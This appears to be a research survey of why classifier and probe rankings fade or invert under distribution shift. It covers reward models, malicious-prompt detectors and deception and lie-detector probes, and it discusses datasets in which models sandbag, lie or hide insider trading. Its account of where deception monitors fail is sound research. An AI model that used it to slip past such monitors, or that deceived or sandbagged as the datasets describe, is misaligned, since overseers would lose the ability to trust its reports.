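Ordering shifts by intuition can be misleading, as a study of language models shows. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 shifts for reward models, which are classifiers that judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. Some shifts were "extreme", such as training on programming tasks and testing on US history. Others were "probing" shifts, designed to expose a particular error. In one, the better response was always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test.

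A model trained on the programming tasks chose the better response to history questions 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probing shifts were much harder, even when the test instructions looked ordinary. Models trained on standard instructions often preferred disobedient responses if the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. The best training method scored near or below chance on six of 15 selected difficult shifts.

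Clymer and colleagues warn that the good results on extreme shifts don't show that the models had learned to judge instruction-following. Choosing the response that is more predictable to a language model also worked well on many of those test sets, and the accuracy of this rule had a correlation of 0.7 with the models' accuracy after training. A test set on a very different topic can therefore be easy if the same shortcut works on both the training and test data.

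### Leaving out one dataset at a time

If many datasets already exist for a task, researchers can train on all but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat this for every dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this method to probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 public collections with a total of 105,000 prompts. The AUC fell from 0.996 with ordinary random splits to 0.912 with whole datasets left out, the latter computed over all the held-out predictions together.

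The likely reason is that many of these datasets contain only one class. If every prompt in a collection of office emails is harmless, a probe can do well in training by recognising emails. Fomin found that a simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's activations with 89% to 97% accuracy, depending on the kind of features. However, removing a set of apparent shortcut features hardly changed the results, so Fomin does not claim that these features caused the gap.

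David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the test with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. A linear probe that reads the activations at one position had an AUC of 0.998 with random splits and a mean AUC of 0.814 on held-out datasets. The best of five kinds of probe, which combines information from all positions in the prompt, had a mean of 0.918.

These means come from only seven datasets, because the other 22 contain a single class and so have no AUC. For those, the researchers could only report accuracy at a fixed threshold. On one collection of harmless conversations about using software tools, all five probes had accuracy below 3%, which means they flagged nearly every conversation as malicious. This may be a ranking failure, or the new format may have raised every score.

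Leaving out datasets takes little compute if the classifier is a probe. Researchers don't need a theory of how the datasets differ, so the method also tests for differences that nobody thought to list. But it does not produce a graded series by itself, because each dataset differs from the others in many ways at once. Researchers can sort the held-out sets afterwards with a distance measure, though the cause of any low score will still be uncertain.

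The results also depend on what remains in the training data. If two datasets are near copies, leaving one out hardly shifts the distribution. Fomin therefore merged two collections that both used the same instructions about guarding a password. More generally, Fomin notes that the method understates the problem when the datasets were made in similar ways.

### Crossed designs

Where researchers suspect a particular shortcut, they can make it vary independently of the concept. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, did this with 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not it is true. The researchers called a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world. Their examples include all four combinations:

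| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

The researchers asked language models to judge whether arguments were valid. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged 100% of the valid arguments with plausible conclusions, but only 60.9% of those with implausible ones. For invalid arguments, it was correct on 67.5% of those with plausible conclusions and 98.0% of those with implausible ones. The researchers summarise this as a "content effect", the average gain in accuracy when plausibility points to the right answer. Here it is ((100 − 60.9)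 + (98.0 − 67.5)) / 2, or about 35 percentage points. It fell to about 10 points when the model reasoned step by step.

The overall accuracy of 82% mostly hides this pattern, and an overall AUC can hide even more. Suppose a probe for validity scores only plausibility, and the four groups are equally large. Valid arguments with plausible conclusions always score above invalid ones with implausible conclusions, so the AUC for that comparison is 1. Valid arguments with implausible conclusions always score below invalid ones with plausible conclusions, so that AUC is 0. In the other two comparisons, both sides are equally plausible, so the AUC is 0.5. The overall AUC is the average of these four, 0.5, which looks like random scoring. Researchers should therefore report the four AUCs separately, because only the comparison in which concept and shortcut conflict can reveal an inversion.

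A crossed design can also rule out a confound as the main explanation for a classifier's success. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests whether probes for grammatical sentences merely detect plausible ones. The probes were trained only on plausible sentences. Their signal was modestly weaker on implausible sentences, so plausibility could not explain most of their success.

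Crossed sets are hard to extend because each added factor with two values doubles the number of groups, and natural examples of some combinations are rare. Crossed sets also test only for shortcuts that the researchers thought of, whereas leaving out whole datasets can reveal others.

### A five-step series for a truth probe

For example, a linear probe might learn to separate true from false statements by training on short affirmative sentences about cities, such as "The city of Lyon is in France", half of them true. A statement is labelled positive if the whole sentence, including any "not", is true today. The test sets may vary in topic, wording and format, but higher scores mean "true" in all of them.

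| Step | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Held-out statements | Only the cities | "The city of Kyoto is in Japan." (true) |
| 2. New topic | Animals replace cities | "Elephants lay eggs." (false) |
| 3. Negated wording | "Not" is added to the step 2 statements | "Elephants do not lay eggs." (true) |
| 4. New format | The step 2 statements appear as replies in a chat | "Elephants lay eggs", after a request for a fact (false) |
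| 5. Truth crossed with plausibility | Half the true and half the false statements about animals sound unlikely | "Wombats produce cube-shaped droppings." (true) |

Steps 3, 4 and 5 all start from step 2, so a failure on negation does not affect the result for the chat format. For step 1, it is best to split the data by city rather than by sentence. Otherwise the same city could appear in both training and testing, once in a true statement and once in a false one.

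Negating a statement flips its label but changes few of its words. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses pairs of affirmative and negated statements, along with compound statements built with "and" or "or". The negated set should not include affirmative statements, because a probe that ignores "not" has an AUC close to 0 on negated statements alone but about 0.5 on an equal mixture of both kinds.

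The chat format in step 4 keeps the same sentences but changes the text before them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes training data in this format, where the user asks the model to state a fact and the statement appears as the answer. It reports that a probe trained on bare statements can perform poorly in chats.

For step 5, "plausible" cannot mean "true", as it did for the syllogisms, because truth is now the concept under test. It has to mean that a statement sounds likely to someone who does not know the answer. Volunteers could rate this before seeing the labels. Four statements about animals show the combinations:

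| | Sounds likely | Sounds unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Cheetahs run faster than elephants." | "Wombats produce cube-shaped droppings." |
| False | "Bats are blind." | "Elephants lay eggs." |

The following AUCs are invented to show what different patterns would suggest. The last AUC is for a test set of true statements that sound unlikely and false ones that sound likely.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 (conflict) | Likely explanation |
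|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | One decision rule works across all the tested changes. |
| 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | The probe learned something specific to cities. |
| 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.86 | The probe detects whether the things mentioned belong together and ignores "not", or the labels were not swapped. |
| 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.87 | The chat format changes the activations, or the software reads them at the wrong position. |
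| 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.12 | The probe detects what sounds likely. |

A score that falls at step 2 and recovers at step 3 would be odd, since step 3 uses the same animals, and would be a reason to look for label errors before proposing a theory about the probe. If the AUC is already low at step 1, the probe has learned little that could transfer, and the later steps are not worth interpreting.

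### Three controls

A low score can also mean that no classifier could do well on the test set with the same features. A target-trained reference, fitted to part of the shifted data and tested on the rest, shows whether this is the case. Without it, a failure to transfer looks the same as a test set that is unlearnable or full of random label errors.

Shi and colleagues joined each photograph of a car or an aeroplane to a handwritten digit. In training, cars always came with a 0 and aeroplanes with a 1. In the shifted data the pairing was random, and the task was to name the vehicle. With the last layer from the original training, the self-supervised networks and the supervised network all scored about 51% on the shifted images. The researchers then retrained only the last layer on shifted images, which raised the self-supervised networks' score to 86% but left the supervised network at about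 51%. The self-supervised features therefore contained information about the vehicle that the original last layer did not use. A linear classifier could hardly find that information in the supervised features.

A target-trained reference can score too high. Clymer and colleagues point out that it may learn facts or skills that the original model lacked, so they trained it on at most 650 examples. It may also find shortcuts in the shifted data. In some of their test sets, certain phrases in the prompt always came with the correct answer, so they made cleaned versions of these sets for training and testing the reference. The reference was close to 100% accurate on most of the 69 shifts, so impossible tests did not cause the low transfer scores.

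In other cases the reference falls too. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, changing the word order and translating them. They ordered the altered sets by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. They trained and tested each probe on the same kind of altered text, which makes these probes target-trained references. On one collection of simple statements, the AUC was at least 0.96 for the original wording and declined as the text became more unusual. So if a probe trained on clean text does badly on heavily misspelled text, part of the loss may come from the language model's representation of the statements.

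A high reference score does not rule out systematic label errors. If every label in the negated set is reversed, a new classifier can still learn the labels perfectly, while the original probe will appear inverted. Only checking the labels directly can expose this mistake.

Another control is a baseline trained and tested in the same way as the probe, but using only surface features of the text, such as counts of words and letter sequences. If it does as well as the probe, the scores are no evidence that the language model's activations contribute anything more. The baseline can also reveal that a test set reverses a verbal clue. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) found that such a baseline scored 0% on "smaller than" statements after training on "larger than" ones.

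Finally, researchers need to check that they are extracting the right features. They can run the training statements through the new software and confirm that the probe gives the same scores as before. On the shifted data, they can train a quick probe for something easy, such as the topic of a statement. If that fails, the activations may come from the wrong layer or from padding. The position also matters, because a chat format adds tokens after the statement. On one held-out dataset of malicious emails, Fomin got 71% accuracy with activations from the end of the user's message and 29% with those from the last position before the model's reply. On another dataset, of harmful requests, the later position was better, at 65% against 43%.

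## How can a ranking reverse instead of fading to chance?

As data become less familiar, some shifts make a classifier's scores unrelated to the label, so its AUC falls to 0.5 and stays there. Other shifts push the AUC below 0.5 because the scores still depend on something related to the label, but that relation has reversed. Howard (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, explains that the two classes' score distributions are then in the wrong order but may still be well separated.

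### The signal-to-noise ratio

Suppose the scores of the positives follow a normal distribution with mean m₊, and those of the negatives a normal distribution with mean m₋. Both have the same standard deviation σ. The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = (m₊ − m₋) / σ

To get the AUC, take a random positive and a random negative and subtract their scores: D = s⁺ − s⁻. The pair is in the right order if D is above zero. When two independent normal variables are subtracted, the result is also normal, its mean is the difference of their means, and its variance is the sum of their variances. So D has mean m₊ − m₋ and variance 2σ², and

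AUC = Pr(D > 0) = Φ((m₊ − m₋) / (σ√2)) = Φ(SNR/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An SNR of 2 gives an AUC of 0.921, an SNR of 1 gives 0.760, and an SNR of 0 gives 0.5. The formula continues in the same way below zero, where an SNR of −1 gives 0.240 and an SNR of −2 gives 0.079. An AUC of 0.5 is therefore the middle of the scale and not its floor.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, write the same ratio for a linear probe with weights w:

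SNR(w) = w · δ / √(wᵀΣw)

Here δ lists the difference between the two classes' means for each activation, and Σ is the average of the two classes' covariance matrices, which describe how the activations vary together within a class. Only the scores have to be normal, not the activations. Scores are often roughly normal because each one adds up thousands of activations. The researchers found that the skewness of their probes' scores, which is 0 for a normal distribution, was within ±0.5 in 73% of cases.

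The denominator of the SNR is always positive, so a shift that only makes the scores noisier cannot reverse the ranking. If the spread doubles and the gap stays the same, an SNR of 2 becomes 1 and the AUC falls from 0.921 to 0.760. More noise would bring the AUC closer to 0.5 but never below it. The AUC falls below 0.5 only if the gap changes sign. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* proves that, with normal scores, the AUC is above 0.5 if and only if the positives have the higher mean, even if the two classes have different spreads.

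For some score distributions, the AUC can be below 0.5 even when the positives have a higher mean score than the negatives. Suppose every negative scores 1, while 60% of the positives score 0 and the rest score 10. The positives have a mean of 4, but the AUC is 0.4.

### An example with two features

The gap can change sign even if the concept the classifier should detect is as visible as before. For example, suppose a classifier uses two features, a concept feature and a shortcut feature. Within each class, the features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, the positives' mean is higher than the negatives' by 1 on the concept feature and by 2 on the shortcut feature.

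The weights with the highest SNR are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, a result that Ronald Fisher published in 1936. For independent features with unit variance, Σ⁻¹δ equals the gaps, (1, 2), so the score is the concept feature plus twice the shortcut feature. The gap between the classes' mean scores is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the variance within each class is 1² + 2² = 5. The SNR is 5/√5, or about 2.24, and the AUC is 0.943.

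Now keep the weights and test the classifier on data where the shortcut feature has a different gap, *g*. The concept gap stays at 1. The AUC becomes

AUC = Φ((1 + 2*g*) / √10)

The last column of the table shows the AUC of a classifier with the best weights for each test set, as a target-trained reference.

| Shortcut gap | Gap between mean scores | SNR | AUC, original weights | AUC, retrained |
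|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (training) | 5 | 2.24 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.34 | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.624 | 0.760 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.785 |
| −2 | −3 | −1.34 | 0.171 | 0.943 |

A classifier that used only the concept feature would have an AUC of 0.760 in every row. The original classifier does worse at a shortcut gap of 0, because the shortcut feature is pure noise there but still has twice the weight of the concept feature.

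When the shortcut feature's gap is −0.5, both features carry information about the label, but the original classifier is at chance because the concept feature adds 1 to the difference between the mean scores and the shortcut feature subtracts 1. Someone who tested only on this set might conclude that the classifier had learned nothing about the concept. In the last row, the shortcut has fully reversed and the AUC is 0.171. This test set is no harder than the training data, since a retrained classifier reaches 0.943 again by giving the shortcut feature a weight of −2.

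The ranking reverses more easily if the shortcut was stronger in training. If the training gaps are *c* for the concept and *t* for the shortcut, the weights are (*c*, *t*). The gap between the mean scores on new data is then *c*² + *tg*, where *g* is the shortcut's gap on that data, so the ranking reverses if *g* is below −*c*²/*t*. With a concept gap of 1, that limit is −0.5 for a training shortcut gap of 2 and −0.25 for a gap of 4, although the AUC in training rises to 0.998 in the second case. If the training shortcut gap is 0.5, even a complete reversal to −0.5 leaves the AUC at 0.68. In this model, a complete reversal of the shortcut inverts the ranking only if the shortcut was the stronger feature in training.

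Ordinary training favors the shortcut, since leaving it out would lower the AUC on the training distribution from 0.943 to 0.760. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) proves that, for normally distributed features, the best linear classifier for a given environment also uses features whose link to the label is specific to that environment. Training on several environments helps only if there are enough of them. The same paper shows that when there are no more environments than shortcut features, a classifier can behave consistently in every environment and still rely on shortcuts. Theorists often study the worst case. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021), for example, pairs each training environment with a test environment in which the shortcut features' means have the opposite sign.

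A ranking can also reverse without any shortcut changing direction. Suppose the second feature has no gap in training, but its noise has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise in the concept feature. This second feature might be text length, if length slightly raises the concept feature. The best weights are then (1, −0.8), because subtracting the second feature cancels much of the noise. This raises the AUC from 0.760 to 0.881. If the positives in a new test set are longer, with a gap of 2 on the second feature, the gap between the mean scores is 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. The standard deviation is 0.6, so the SNR is −1 and the AUC is 0.240. A search for features that predicted the label in training would have missed length.

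### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is the best-known image dataset with a built-in reversal. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made it from handwritten digits for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, flipped 25% of the labels at random, and then coloured each image red or green. Colour agreed with the final label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in another, and 10% in the test set.

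Flipping some of the labels reduces shape's agreement with the label to 75%, below colour's average of 85% in training. Without the flips, shape would predict the label perfectly, and a classifier could ignore colour. As in the last row of the two-feature example, the shortcut (colour) is stronger than the concept (shape) in training, and then its relationship with the label reverses.

| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
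|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone, read perfectly (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

The paper proposes a training method called invariant risk minimization, which penalises a network if the best final layer for one training set differs from the best one for the other. Colour is more reliable in one set than in the other, so the penalty discourages the network from using it.

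Arjovsky and colleagues report accuracy, but for a classifier that uses colour alone, the AUC is the same number. As with the green pictures in the earlier example, it equals the share *p* of images whose colour agrees with the label. A random pair is in the right order with probability *p*² and tied with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so

AUC = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*

So the AUC of this classifier is 0.80 and 0.90 on the two training sets and 0.10 on the test set.

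A classifier that also uses shape does slightly better. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses a simplified version in which each image is just two bits, one for shape and one for colour. The best score for the combined training data adds or subtracts 1.73 for colour and 1.10 for shape, the log odds that each is right. With these weights, the AUC is 0.914 on the combined training data and 0.145 on the test data. Shape still predicts the label in the test data, but colour has the larger weight, so it determines the sign of the score whenever the two disagree.

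Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) repeated the experiment in *Fishr* and also tested the network on grey digits. Their ordinarily trained network classified 14.0% of the coloured test images correctly, but 71.0% when the digits were grey. It had therefore learned to recognise shapes well enough to come close to the 75% limit, but the colours overrode this. Removing the colour helps more than breaking its link with the label would, because random colours would still add noise to the scores. Ramé and colleagues regard Colored MNIST as a proof of concept from which little can be concluded about real-world data. Its designers chose the reversal, so it cannot be used to estimate how often reversals occur by accident, but researchers have also seen them in real systems.

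### Comparing two probes with the Mahalanobis cosine

In real activations, nobody knows in advance which of the thousands of dimensions carry a concept and which carry a shortcut. One way to study a reversal is to compare the original probe's weights, u, with the weights, v, of a reference probe trained on the target data. The comparison usually uses the cosine of the angle between them, u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

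The ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal importance, even those in which the data hardly vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that their activations had 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimensionality below 100. In the thousands of remaining dimensions, two probes can have very different weights without this affecting their scores much. The researchers therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS), which includes the covariance matrix C of the test data:

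MCS(u, v) = uᵀCv / (√(uᵀCu) √(vᵀCv))

The MCS of two probes equals the correlation between their scores on the test data. Suppose the data have two uncorrelated dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they look nearly opposite. Their MCS is 0.995, because the dimension on which they disagree contributes almost nothing to either score.

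The team trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements and deceptive answers from the language model Llama-3.3-70B, and tested each probe on the other datasets. The relationship between MCS and AUC was almost perfectly linear, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would mean that every point lay on the line. In the later paper by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, the R² on truth data was again 0.98 for MCS, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary cosine. They repeated the comparison with other layers, two smaller models, and datasets on gender classification and general language tasks. Across all eight conditions, the R² stayed above 0.93 for MCS but fell as low as 0.06 for the ordinary cosine. In each test they trained the reference and estimated C on half of the target data and measured the AUC on the other half, so the fit does not come from reusing the same examples.

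The SNR explains why the relation is nearly straight. Let *s* be the original probe's SNR on the test data and *z* the highest SNR that any linear probe could have there, known as the Fisher distance. If the classes are equally common and the reference has the best possible weights,

MCS = (*s*/*z*) √((1 + *z*²/4) / (1 + *s*²/4))

When *z* is large, this is close to *s*/√(4 + *s*²). Plotted against *s*, both this expression and the AUC are S-shaped curves that are steepest at zero and level off at either end. Plotted against each other, the bends largely cancel. An SNR of 1 gives an MCS of 0.447 and an AUC of 0.760, and an SNR of 2 gives 0.707 and 0.921. Near the centre, the line is roughly

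AUC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 × MCS

It has to flatten near the ends, since AUC cannot exceed 1 or fall below 0.

The MCS has the same sign as *s*, so under these assumptions a negative MCS means the ranking is inverted. In the last row of the two-feature example, the original weights are (1, 2) and the retrained weights are (1, −2). Their MCS is −0.75, and the original classifier's AUC is 0.171. The straight line gives an AUC of 0.08, which is too low because *z* is only 2.24 here and the approximation requires much larger values.

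Ying and colleagues tested this weakness and three others:

- In simulated tasks with Fisher distances between 0.1 and 2, each task followed its own line with its own slope. One line through all of them had an R² of 0.67.
- In simulated data where positives made up between 50% and 0.4% of the examples, the slope also varied, and the R² was 0.84.
- On the real truth data, using only the covariance within each class reduced the R² from 0.98 to 0.83. The MCS then equals *s*/*z*, which does not level off, so the bend in the AUC curve remains.
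- A reference probe whose weights were simply the difference between the class means reduced it to 0.79, because such weights can be far from the best ones.

The Fisher distances for the real datasets were all above 20, which is partly why one line fits so well. An SNR that high implies practically perfect separation, whereas an AUC of 0.95 needs an SNR of only 2.3. The researchers computed these distances on the same half of the data used for fitting. Some of the datasets have only a few hundred examples, far fewer than the number of activations, so overfitting probably inflated the distances. This weakens the formula as an explanation of the measured R² values, but doesn't affect the values themselves, which come from held-out AUCs.

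MCS also needs labelled examples from the target distribution to train the reference. Anyone with those labels can measure the original probe's AUC directly, so MCS is of little use as a forecast. It is more useful for explaining a result, for example by showing whether two probes with very different weights rank the test data in the same way. Ying and colleagues suggest that future work could find the reference without labels. Such a method could tell a strong relation from a weak one, but it would need other information to determine which end of the reference's scale means "positive", and so to distinguish an AUC of 0.17 from one of 0.83.

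### When the curve crosses the diagonal

The formula for AUC barely changes if the two classes have different spreads, σ₊ and σ₋. The variance of D is then σ₊² + σ₋², and

AUC = Φ((m₊ − m₋) / √(σ₊² + σ₋²))

The shape of the ROC curve changes more. With equal spreads, it stays on one side of the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the true and false positive rates are equal. With unequal spreads, it always crosses the diagonal somewhere. Setting the two rates equal shows that this happens at a false positive rate of Φ(*q*), where

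*q* = (m₊ − m₋) / (σ₊ − σ₋)

*Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* (Glehr, Riquelme and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the negatives' scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the positives' scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The AUC is 0.67. Here *q* is 1, so the ROC curve crosses the diagonal at a threshold of 4, where the false positive rate is 0.84. High scores indicate a positive, as intended, but so do very low scores, since 2.3% of the positives score below 2, compared with 0.1% of the negatives.

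If both means are 5, the AUC is exactly 0.5. The scores are still informative, because the positives tend to lie farther from 5 in both directions. Ranking the examples by their distance from 5 gives an AUC of 0.70.

Hidden subgroups can have a similar effect. In another example from Glehr and colleagues, 90% of the positives have the same score distribution as the negatives, and the other 10% score much higher. The AUC is only 0.55, even though a very high score is strong evidence of a positive. They found a real case among 110 melanoma patients on immunotherapy. The frequency of one type of immune cell predicted liver inflammation with an AUC of 0.64, but it was useful only in the roughly half of patients who had been infected with a common virus.

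Parodi, Pistoia and Muselli (2008), in *Not proper ROC curves as new tool*, looked for such patterns in the activity of 4,026 genes in 14 samples of normal blood cells and 20 of lymphoma. Instead of the area under the curve, they measured the area between the curve and the diagonal, which counts departures on either side. They found 16 genes whose curves crossed the diagonal. Standard selection by AUC or a t-test had missed all of them. For 13 of the genes, the shape of the curve pointed to known subgroups, such as two different types of lymphoma. Some of the 16 may be chance findings, since the study had few samples and many genes, and the researchers accepted an estimated false discovery rate of 15%.

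It is less clear how common such curves are in other fields. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* (Hillis, Smith and Chen, 2022) cites evidence that they do not appear when researchers fit ROC curves to reliable radiology data. This makes sense because radiologists' ratings should rise steadily with the likelihood of disease, whereas a probe's scores on shifted data are not guaranteed to rise steadily with the likelihood of the class it detects.

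As with the syllogisms, an overall AUC can hide a reversal in part of a test set. Suppose half of the examples come from the first row of the two-feature table and half from the last, and the shortcut feature has the same overall average in both halves. The original classifier has an AUC of 0.943 on one half and 0.171 on the other, but its overall AUC is 0.59, so its ranking appears to have nearly faded to chance.

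## Which reversals have been observed, and what explained them?

Researchers have reported reversals in language-model probes, image models and medical imaging. In some experiments they built the test set to produce a reversal, so they knew the likely cause in advance. In others they unexpectedly found an AUC below 0.5 and could only suggest a reason.

### Deception probes that rank lies below honest answers

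An experiment from August 2026 tested deception probes on five open language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used three datasets from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour:

- In the roleplaying set, a model plays characters who may lie in free-form dialogues.
- In the insider-trading set, a model may conceal that it traded on inside information.
- In the sandbagging set, a model may deliberately give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

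A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, had written all the responses, and the five small models only read them. For each small model, the experimenter trained one probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, for 30 transfers in all.

On held-out examples from the same dataset, the mean AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91 for each model. Over the 30 transfers, the mean AUC was 0.468, close to chance. Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging were consistently reversed, with AUCs of 0.157, 0.186, 0.205, 0.221 and 0.273. The other 25 transfers averaged about 0.52. The reversal had no obvious relation to model size, since the lowest of the five reversed AUCs came from a model with 8 billion parameters and the highest from one with 9 billion.

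The standard errors of these five AUCs were at most 0.016, so the choice of test examples cannot explain the reversal. But the five results are not independent, because all the models processed the same text and all the probes were trained on the same 287 roleplaying dialogues, of which only 84 were honest. If the honest and deceptive dialogues in this small set happen to differ in some irrelevant way, all five probes could have learned the same mistake.

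The experimenter suspects that the difference in format between free dialogue and multiple-choice answers caused the reversal, but did not test this. Probes trained on the sandbagging set had an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out examples from it, even in the smallest model, which suggests that the set contains an easy shortcut. Format alone cannot fully explain the reversal, because an equal shift in every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Some feature that nobody has identified must also differ between the honest and deceptive multiple-choice answers, in the opposite direction from the one the probe learned.

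*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* gives indirect support for the idea that the probe learned a shortcut. The researchers split activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A language model then read the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component and judged whether they suggested a general difference between honesty and deception. A probe limited to the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one using the ideal components on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. The directions that the ordinary probe weighted most seemed to represent surface features of its training set, which is consistent with a shortcut. However, the smaller gain on sandbagging leaves most of that failure unexplained.

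Apollo Research had earlier published AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The newer results do not contradict these, because the small models were given another model's answers and the probes were trained on different data. Poor transfer also doesn't necessarily mean reversal. Anthropic got open models to lie in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to judge whether they had lied. The AUC was 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training and roughly 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out, which is weak but above chance.

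### Style, geometry and labels

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) investigated why such probes fail, using Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.998 on ordinary text but did much worse when the style changed. A summary of the paper lists eight styles, including pirate talk and Shakespearean English, and gives a mean AUC of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The larger model's probe was therefore close to chance on average, although its AUC on individual styles may have been above or below 0.5.

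Kumar then added some of the styles to the training data. On the styles still left out, the mean AUC rose to 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger one. This is good evidence that narrow training data caused the failure, because the models and the type of probe stayed the same.

Failures to transfer between different kinds of deception are harder to explain. In Kumar's tests, some AUCs were as low as 0.147. One possible reason was that different kinds of deception are easiest to detect at different layers, so the probe might have been applied at the wrong one. Switching to the layer that worked best for the new dataset did not help, which rules out this explanation. Kumar therefore calls the failure geometric, meaning that the direction separating honest from deceptive answers differs between datasets. This doesn't identify the features that make the directions differ, because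 any linear probe that fails where one trained on the new dataset succeeds must have a different direction.

Kumar also tested whether the probes merely detected the model's uncertainty about its next word. Removing the part of the probe scores predictable from this uncertainty lowered the AUC by at most 0.004, so uncertainty was not the explanation.

The labels may be part of the problem. Many deception datasets label an answer as deceptive if the model was told to lie, whether or not it did. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often this label agrees with actual lying, if both instructions are equally common:

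agreement = ½ [(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*ₗ]

Here *d*ₕ is the share of answers that are lies when the model is told to be honest, and *d*ₗ is the share when it is told to lie. According to the summary of Kumar's paper, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive in one dataset may not be lies, because the models answered correctly anyway. If the models never lied when told to be honest (*d*ₕ = 0), only about 80% to 85% of the labels would be correct. A probe trained on such labels can do very well by detecting the instruction, but it may fail on a dataset where the label depends on the answer.

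### Probes that detect compliance

The clearest evidence for a reversed shortcut in language-model probes comes from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Developers train chat models to be honest, so a false answer usually breaks a rule that the model has been trained to follow. A probe trained to detect lies might therefore detect rule-breaking instead. To test this, the paper used questions where the correct answer broke an instruction and the wrong answer followed it. In one example, the instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible replies were (13) and [11].

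They built two other tests in the same way. In the likelihood test, the conversation rewarded wrong answers until the model considered them more probable than correct ones. In the persona test, the model played a character who privately held a false belief but did not have to express it. They tested eight published probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a version of one of these adapted to chats, and a new probe they trained. The table shows the AUCs of the new probe and five of the others. A higher probe score means "true".

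| What the probe learned from | Likelihood test | Persona test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chats | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts stated after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Roleplayed honesty and deception | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
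| The new probe's training data | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe except one had an AUC below 0.4 on the compliance test. Likelihood cannot explain all of these low scores, because the probes in the first and fourth rows ranked the answers perfectly when the true answer was the less likely one, but in reverse when the true answer broke an instruction. The probes in the second and third rows come from Apollo Research's study, so its high published scores on this 70B model do not rule out reversal in those probes.

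The exception had an AUC of 0.956 on the compliance test but 0.000 on the persona test. It came from a single pair of answers to the question "Are you being deceptive?", and its designers chose its score direction by looking at results instead of using the obvious meaning of the answers.

To make the new probe, the researchers added questions about chemical symbols to ordinary true and false statements. They instructed the model to answer each question incorrectly. The training data included both the right and wrong answers, labelled by correctness, so the answers that followed the instruction were labelled incorrect. The new probe's perfect scores are not surprising, because the researchers designed its training data with these tests in mind, so its performance on a separate dataset is more informative.

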